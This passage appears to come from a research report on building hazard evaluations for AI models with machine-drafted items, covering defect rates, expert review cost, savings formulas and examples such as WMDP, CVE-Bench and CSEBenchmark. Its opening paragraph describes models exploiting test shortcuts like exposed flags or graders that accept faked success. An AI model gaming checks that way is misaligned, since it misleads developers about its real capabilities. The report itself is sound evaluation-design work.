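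Other defects push scores up more directly. A hacking task with an exposed flag, a question whose options reveal the answer, or a grader that accepts a faked success lets a model score without the skill. If 15% of tasks have a shortcut that the model always finds, a model that solves 40% of the sound tasks will score 49%. With a threshold of 45%, the developer would apply protections even though the model's real ability is below the threshold. A false alarm is usually less dangerous than failing to notice that a model has crossed the threshold, but it can delay a release and make people less willing to believe the next warning.

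When a set contains both wrong keys and shortcuts, their effects can cancel out and make the total score look right. The team should therefore estimate the rate of each defect separately. It should also count irrelevant items separately, because a model can answer them correctly, and a score that includes them measures something other than the threat.

### What a report should state

A developer can report a partial check in a short paragraph if it records the right information as it goes:

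- How many items the test contains, and how many of them experts checked.
- How the team chose those items, including any groups it sampled separately and any items it picked by hand.
- What counted as a defect, and how many of each kind the reviewers found.
- How many planted defects the reviewers caught, and who confirmed the defects they reported.
- The estimated defect rate with its interval, before and after correction.
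- What the team repaired, and whether anyone checked the repairs.
- The model's score on all items and on the verified subset.

Jung and colleagues come close to this for their medical questions. They report the number of questions checked, separate results for faithfulness, completeness and clarity, a margin of error, and how often the two reviewers agreed.

For the 1,590 items in the sampling example, an honest statement might read: "Experts checked 150 items that software selected at random and confirmed 3 defects. The same experts caught 30 of 50 planted defects. We estimate that 3.3% of the items are defective, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 10.4%." Calling all 1,590 items "expert-verified" would be misleading, just as validating small sets of CyberMetric's questions doesn't verify the rest.

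Scoring the verified subset separately can reveal a problem that the overall score doesn't show. In the example where 15% of the keys were wrong, suppose experts had checked a random 150 items and repaired every defect. The model that scored 81.5% overall would get about 143 of the 150 right, or 95%, with an interval from 91% to 98%, so even this small subset would show that it was above the 85% threshold. The comparison works only if the team chose the 150 at random and kept the hard items in. If experts verified only the items that were easy to check, a higher score on the subset could just mean that those questions were easier.

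## What checking costs, and whether it replaces writing as the bottleneck

Checking all 2,000 drafts takes about 13 times as many reviews as checking a random sample of 150. Machine drafting saves experts time only if reviewing the drafts takes them less time than writing the items themselves.

### The cost of one accepted item

A rejected draft uses up expert time without adding to the test. To find the cost of an accepted item, a developer therefore divides the cost of making and checking one draft by the yield, then adds a share of the project's fixed costs:

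cost per accepted item = [*g* + *w*(*nr* + *qt* + *uv*)] ÷ *y* + *F* ÷ *M*

- *g* is the cost of drafting one item and filtering it automatically.
- *w* is the cost of an expert per hour.
- *n* is the number of reviewers per draft, and *r* is the hours each one takes.
- *q* is the share of drafts that go to adjudication, and *t* is the hours each of those takes.
- *u* is the share of drafts that someone repairs, and *v* is the hours per repair.
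- *y* is the yield, counting repaired items as accepted.
- *F* is the total fixed cost, and *M* is the number of accepted items.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues published enough about CSEBenchmark to fill in most of this formula. Experts spent 3.5 minutes on review and about half a minute on repairs per draft, and 96% of drafts were accepted after repairs, so each accepted question took 4.2 minutes of expert time. Projects like this rarely publish what they pay reviewers, but at an assumed rate of $100 an hour, each accepted question would have cost about $7. Drafting accounted for only 2 cents of that, so the experts would have cost more than the model even at 31 cents an hour.

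The repairs didn't save any expert time. Experts spent 100 hours on corrections, which salvaged 1,308 questions at 4.6 minutes each. If the team had discarded every faulty question, review would have taken 4.1 minutes for each of the 9,742 sound ones, so replacing faulty questions with new drafts of the same quality would have taken slightly less time than repairing them. With one reviewer, finding a sound replacement takes *r*/*y* hours on average, where *r* is the hours needed to review a draft and *y* is the yield without repairs. A repair is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If a virology item takes three hours to review and only 30% of drafts pass, a replacement takes ten hours on average, so almost any repair saves time.

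Quick reviews can leave more work for the adjudicator. For *SECURE* (2024), 14 security specialists took an average of 78 minutes to answer 75 questions, about a minute per question, and got roughly a quarter of them wrong. Such reviewers would take about 35 hours to answer 2,000 drafts blind in a first round. Even if every key were correct, they would disagree with about 500 of them, and a senior expert who spent ten minutes on each disagreement would need another 86 hours.

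Failed drafts can also cost more to make than successful ones, at least for security tasks. Ullah and colleagues found that CVE-GENIE cost $2 per success and up to $4 per failure. At a 51% success rate, failed attempts could add almost $4 to the cost of each usable reproduction. Nguyen and colleagues limited such losses by stopping their agents after $2 or 90 minutes. With 60 accepted results from 110 attempts, the machine cost was at most $3.67 per accepted result.

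### Costs that come before the first review

The fixed costs include recruiting and vetting experts, training them to apply the same standard, and setting up a secure system for reading the drafts. If these came to $150,000 (an invented figure), they would add $1,500 to each item in a test of 100 but only about $90 to each of 1,675 accepted drafts. A developer whose experts write hazardous items by hand has most of the same costs, so these costs are a stronger reason to build a larger test than to choose machine drafting.

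Seeded items take a lot of expert time. Measuring 14 reviewers with 14 planted defects each takes 196 reviews, and adding the same number of sound items doubles that to 392. In the earlier example, the filter flagged 410 drafts, so measuring the reviewers would take nearly as long as reviewing those drafts. The developer can reuse the results for later batches if the reviewers and the type of item stay the same.

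Vetting reviewers also takes time that a developer may not have. If it takes two months and the model is due for release in six weeks, a larger budget won't add any reviewers in time.

Running a finished test can cost more than drafting it. Testing 12 models on CSEBenchmark cost $2,140, nine times as much as drafting the questions. For SecProbe, Luo, Huang and colleagues put the model cost of building a task at about 64 cents, or $226 for all 353. They budgeted about $5,000 to run nine models on those tasks with two agent programs.

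### What hazard tests have cost

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the few published budgets for an expert-written hazard test. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cost over $200,000, or about $48 each. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that the version now in use has 3,668 questions, and dividing the same budget by that number raises the cost to about $55 per question.

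At $100 an hour, WMDP's $48 per question covers 29 minutes to write the question and check it twice. Either the questions were quick to write or the budget left out some of the work. WMDP has 54 authors, and some may have worked without charging their time to the project. The $500,000 in prizes for Humanity's Last Exam comes to $200 for each of its 2,500 questions, not counting the cost of review. So $48 is probably too low an estimate for the difficult items developers need now.

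Tasks take much longer to build. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) has 40 tasks in which an AI agent attacks a real web application with a known critical vulnerability. Setting up each application and reproducing the attack typically took 5 to 24 hours, so the whole set would have taken 200 to 960 hours.

At the other extreme, *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) needs no experts. Models wrote questions from a few Wikipedia pages on each of seven subjects, including astronomy and anatomy. Each subject took under five minutes and cost under $2.

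| Test | How the items were made | Total cost | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Experts wrote and checked 4,157 questions | Over $200,000 | Over $48 |
| CVE-Bench | Researchers built 40 attack tasks | 200–960 hours | 5–24 hours |
| CSEBenchmark | A model drafted the questions, and experts checked them and kept 11,050 | $234.50 and 772 expert hours | 2 cents and 4.2 minutes |
| SecProbe | AI agents built 353 repair tasks | About $226 | 64 cents |
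| YourBench | Models wrote questions on seven subjects | Under $15 | Under $2 per subject |

These costs also depend on how long a test stays useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) still used WMDP's 408 chemistry questions more than two and a half years after their release, which means the original $200,000 cost has been spread across many developers. But Meta found that three open models scored 83% to 86% on the biology questions, which leaves little room to distinguish stronger models.

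CVE-Bench became outdated faster. It took up to 960 hours of work, but the original version challenged the best models for less than a year. The best agents solved 13% of its tasks in March 2025, and *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. CVE-Bench's builders also had to revise the grading after a later audit found problems with validity.

### The limit on savings

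Suppose that an expert takes *a* hours to write an item, that another expert takes *r* hours to review it, and that every hand-written item passes. An accepted item then takes *a* + *r* expert hours. If a model writes the drafts and a share *y* of them passes, an accepted item takes *r*/*y* hours. Machine drafting therefore saves expert time by a factor of

savings factor = (*a* + *r*) ÷ (*r*/*y*) = *y*(1 + *a*/*r*)

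A factor below 1 is a loss. The break-even yield, at which the two methods take equally long, is

break-even yield = *r* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

| Hours to write | Hours to review | Yield | Hours per item, by hand | Hours per item, machine-drafted | Savings factor | Break-even yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 84% | 5 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 84% | 7 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 43% |
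| 4 | 3 | 30% | 7 | 10 | 0.7 | 43% |

Even if drafts take no expert time to produce and all of them pass, the savings factor can't exceed 1 + *a*/*r*. If an item takes as long to review as to write, machine drafting can at best halve the expert time. Adding reviewers lowers the limit, because each one adds the same number of hours to a hand-written item as to a perfect machine draft. If writing takes four hours and each review takes one, the limit is 5 with one reviewer, 3 with two and 2.3 with three.

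### Human drafts fail too

Assuming that every hand-written item passes overstates how many usable items human writers produce. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI made TroubleshootingBench, a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Biologists with PhDs wrote protocols they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. For each protocol, they wrote three questions by introducing an error and describing how the experiment would go wrong. The experts submitted over 100 protocols and checked one another's work, after which OpenAI kept 52, or at most about half. Another 12 experts then answered one question per protocol so that OpenAI could compare models with people.

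If a share *h* of hand-written items passes, the savings factor becomes

savings factor = (*y*/*h*)(1 + *a*/*r*)

With *h* at 52%, the last row of the table changes from a loss to a gain. Each accepted hand-written item takes 13.5 hours, compared with 10 hours for a machine-drafted one, and the break-even yield falls from 43% to 22%. But OpenAI may have dropped some sound protocols because it wanted only the best ones. A fair comparison would have the same reviewers judge both kinds of draft by the same standard, without knowing which drafts came from a machine.

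Two of the formula's other assumptions favor machine drafting. The first is that both kinds of draft take the same time to review, but a human writer can explain where an answer came from, which may save the reviewer hours of searching. The second is that the writer works without AI. If a model cuts the writing time from four hours to one by turning an expert's idea into a finished item, that item takes four hours in total, including a three-hour review. Fully machine-drafted items would then need a yield of 75% to match that.

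### Full, filtered and sampled review

In the earlier example of 2,000 drafts, the developer's choice of which drafts the experts read has these results:

| What the experts read | Reviews | Items left in the set | Items an expert approved | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 drafts | 2,000 | 1,675 | 1,675 | 3.6% |
| The 410 flagged drafts | 410 | 1,800 | 210 | 6.0% |
| The 410 flagged drafts and a random 150 of the rest | 560 | 1,788 | 348 | 5.8% |
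| A random 150 drafts, with no filter | 150 | 1,976 | 126 | 14.3% |

If each review takes an hour and writing an item takes four, reviewing all 2,000 drafts takes 2,000 hours, the same time as writing and reviewing 400 items by hand. Full review therefore saves time if more than 400 drafts are accepted. Writing and reviewing the 1,675 accepted items by hand would have taken 8,375 hours.

Filtered review takes 410 hours and leaves a set of 1,800 items, but an expert has approved only 210 of them. That is almost two hours per approved item, compared with 1.2 hours under full review, because more than half of the flagged drafts are defective and experts spend much of their time rejecting them. Filtered review does remove defects faster, with 192 removed in 410 hours, compared with 240 in 2,000 hours under full review.

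Experts therefore remove the most defects per hour by reading flagged drafts, but they approve the most items per hour by reading unflagged ones, because they accept about 92% of those. A developer who wants a verified subset of 200 items would need experts to read about 217 randomly chosen unflagged drafts, though the filter may have flagged many of the hardest drafts, which the subset would then miss.

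Checking a sample of 150 drafts removes few defects, but it yields an estimate of the defect rate and 126 approved items. The checking takes 150 hours, whereas writing and reviewing those 126 items by hand would take 630.

### What professional exams show

Exam makers were generating items automatically before language models existed. *STAIR-AIG* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional method, which was to put different words or numbers into a template. The method is still useful in biology. For one part of *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on biology research, an in-house biologist wrote 20 templates for questions about DNA and protein sequences, and the team expanded each into 20 variants. If a template took 20 hours to write and check, each of the 400 questions would take one expert hour. But one mistake in a template could spoil all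 20 of its questions, and the set tests only 20 kinds of problem.

Exam makers now use language models too. Duolingo, whose English test many people take for university admission, adopted machine drafting after its developers had spent "countless hours" researching and writing content. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) describes the company's process, called the Item Factory. Software first checks basic requirements such as length, grammar and spelling, then human experts review the items twice, once for quality and once for fairness and bias. The paper states that the Item Factory "greatly accelerates" production, which is good evidence that machine drafting can produce more items with people still reviewing them, though it doesn't measure expert hours per accepted item.

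Kim, Li and colleagues provide some evidence on yield. An expert and four OpenAI models reviewed 24 machine-drafted items on critical thinking. The average and spread of the expert's overall ratings for the 18 multiple-choice items are possible only if the expert rated 6 as ready to use, 10 as needing revision and 2 as unusable. So the yield was 33% without revision and could reach 89% with it. If such an item takes as long to review as to write, the break-even yield is 50%, so a developer who discarded every draft that needed revision would lose time.

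The models were more lenient than the expert. GPT-4.5-preview rated 11 of the 18 items ready to use, and no model gave any item the lowest overall rating. *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items* (Kim, Khalil and Shin) lists faults that the expert found and the models missed, including an answer that appeared word for word in the passage. These models are old, and the study had only one human reviewer, who may have been unusually strict. But most of the items needed an expert's changes even though they were written for seventh and eighth graders.

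To raise the yield with little effort, the team also had the model write ten answer options for each multiple-choice item, though the real test uses four, so that the reviewer wouldn't be left with only bad options. A maker of biosecurity questions could do the same, but the expert would have to check six extra options per question.

Makers of English exams have two advantages over developers of hazard tests. Many people can review their questions without creating a security risk, and large numbers of test-takers help find the faults that reviewers miss. Duolingo, for example, tracks each item's difficulty and response times after release, whereas a hazard test may have only a few dozen models as test-takers.

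### The case that the bottleneck shrinks

In the most optimistic view, machine drafting relieves the shortage of experts because judging an item is quicker than writing one. The best evidence comes from security tasks in CVE-Factory, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, where 48 minutes of machine time replaced 5 to 24 hours of expert work per task. Of the finished tasks, 37% failed manual review, so each accepted task required 1.6 manual checks on average. If a check took an hour, an accepted task would need 1.6 expert hours, compared with 6 to 25 for a hand-built task with the same check. Machine drafting would then reduce expert time by a factor of about 4 to 16.

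Even with a three-hour check, the method would save a lot of time in most cases. The comparison isn't exact, because the 5 to 24 hours were for attack tasks and CVE-Factory builds repair tasks. But the method would still usually save time even if an attack grader took several more hours to build. If the team's revised AI judge proves as accurate on new tasks as it was on its first 500, experts could check only a sample, which would save even more time.

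YourBench suggests that some tests need very little checking. Eight models ranked in the same order on its questions as on the original human-written ones, even though nobody had reviewed the new questions. In a separate check of 2,000 YourBench questions, 20 annotators judged about 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source text. A flawed test may still rank models correctly because its flaws often affect all models in much the same way. But a correct ranking doesn't help a developer who has promised to act when a model reaches a fixed score.

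The bottleneck therefore shrinks when an item is slow to build but quick to check, or when the developer only wants to compare models. These cases include many security tasks and biology questions with a reliable written source.

### The case that the bottleneck moves

A more cautious view is that machine drafting changes what experts do without reducing the need for them. Contracted biologists wrote the literature questions in LABBench2, and the same group reviewed them over several rounds alongside in-house experts. If a model had drafted the questions, those biologists would still have had to review them. Diamant and colleagues could generate 100 biology questions for WMDP++ almost for free but couldn't justify the specialist time to check them.

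Expert hours matter more than money here. Suppose a developer has 60 hours from virologists, the most that AgentSLR's six epidemiologists agreed to give, and can't recruit anyone else. If each item takes four hours to write and one hour to review, the virologists could produce 12 items by hand. If they only reviewed machine drafts, with a yield of 84%, they could approve 50. Reviewing would then be the bottleneck, but the test would be about four times as large.

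In much biosecurity work, AI drafting does move the bottleneck from writing to checking, but that description understates the benefit. A developer with a fixed group of experts still gets more items as long as the yield is above break-even. The experts may like the job less, though, since reading drafts all day is duller than writing questions, and a developer that loses reviewers for this reason loses some of the gain.

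### The case that the bottleneck grows

The pessimistic view is that reviewing will take more expert time than writing did, because developers now need harder items. If each review takes three hours and 30% of drafts pass, the same 60 hours would cover 20 drafts and produce 6 items, compared with 8 written by hand. These numbers are plausible for frontier virology. Some claims in the DeepFact study took specialists hours to check, and items with faulty answer keys make up a growing share of those that strong models fail.

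In YourBench, OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions, at 96%, but its questions were among the least varied and were often routine. A developer who raised the yield by drafting similarly routine questions could end up with a test that is too easy. A short useful life also adds reviewing work, because a test replaced every year needs three times as much reviewing over three years as one that lasts all three.

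The unlimited supply of drafts is a weaker argument that checking has replaced writing as the bottleneck. A backlog of 10,000 unread drafts costs almost nothing, and nobody has to review them. The backlog becomes a problem only if the developer feels obliged to use the drafts and puts unchecked items in the test.

Cheap drafts can help even with hard items, because a developer can delete many good drafts and replace them at little cost. If 30 of 100 drafts are acceptable, reviewing all 100 for three hours each takes ten hours per accepted item. If a filter first deletes half of the acceptable drafts and 90% of the others, experts review 22 drafts and accept 15. That takes 4.4 hours per accepted item, less than the seven hours needed to write and review one by hand. Replacing the 15 good drafts that the filter deleted costs very little at two cents a draft.

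This works only if the filter can separate good drafts from bad ones. A filter that deletes at random leaves the yield at 30%, and one that makes the same errors as the drafting model may pass items with wrong answer keys and delete items with correct ones. No published test shows that a filter can separate drafts well enough for items that depend on unwritten laboratory skills. Until one does, developers should expect machine drafts of those items to take more expert time than writing the items from scratch. It makes sense to keep the few available specialists writing, with a model helping on the wording.
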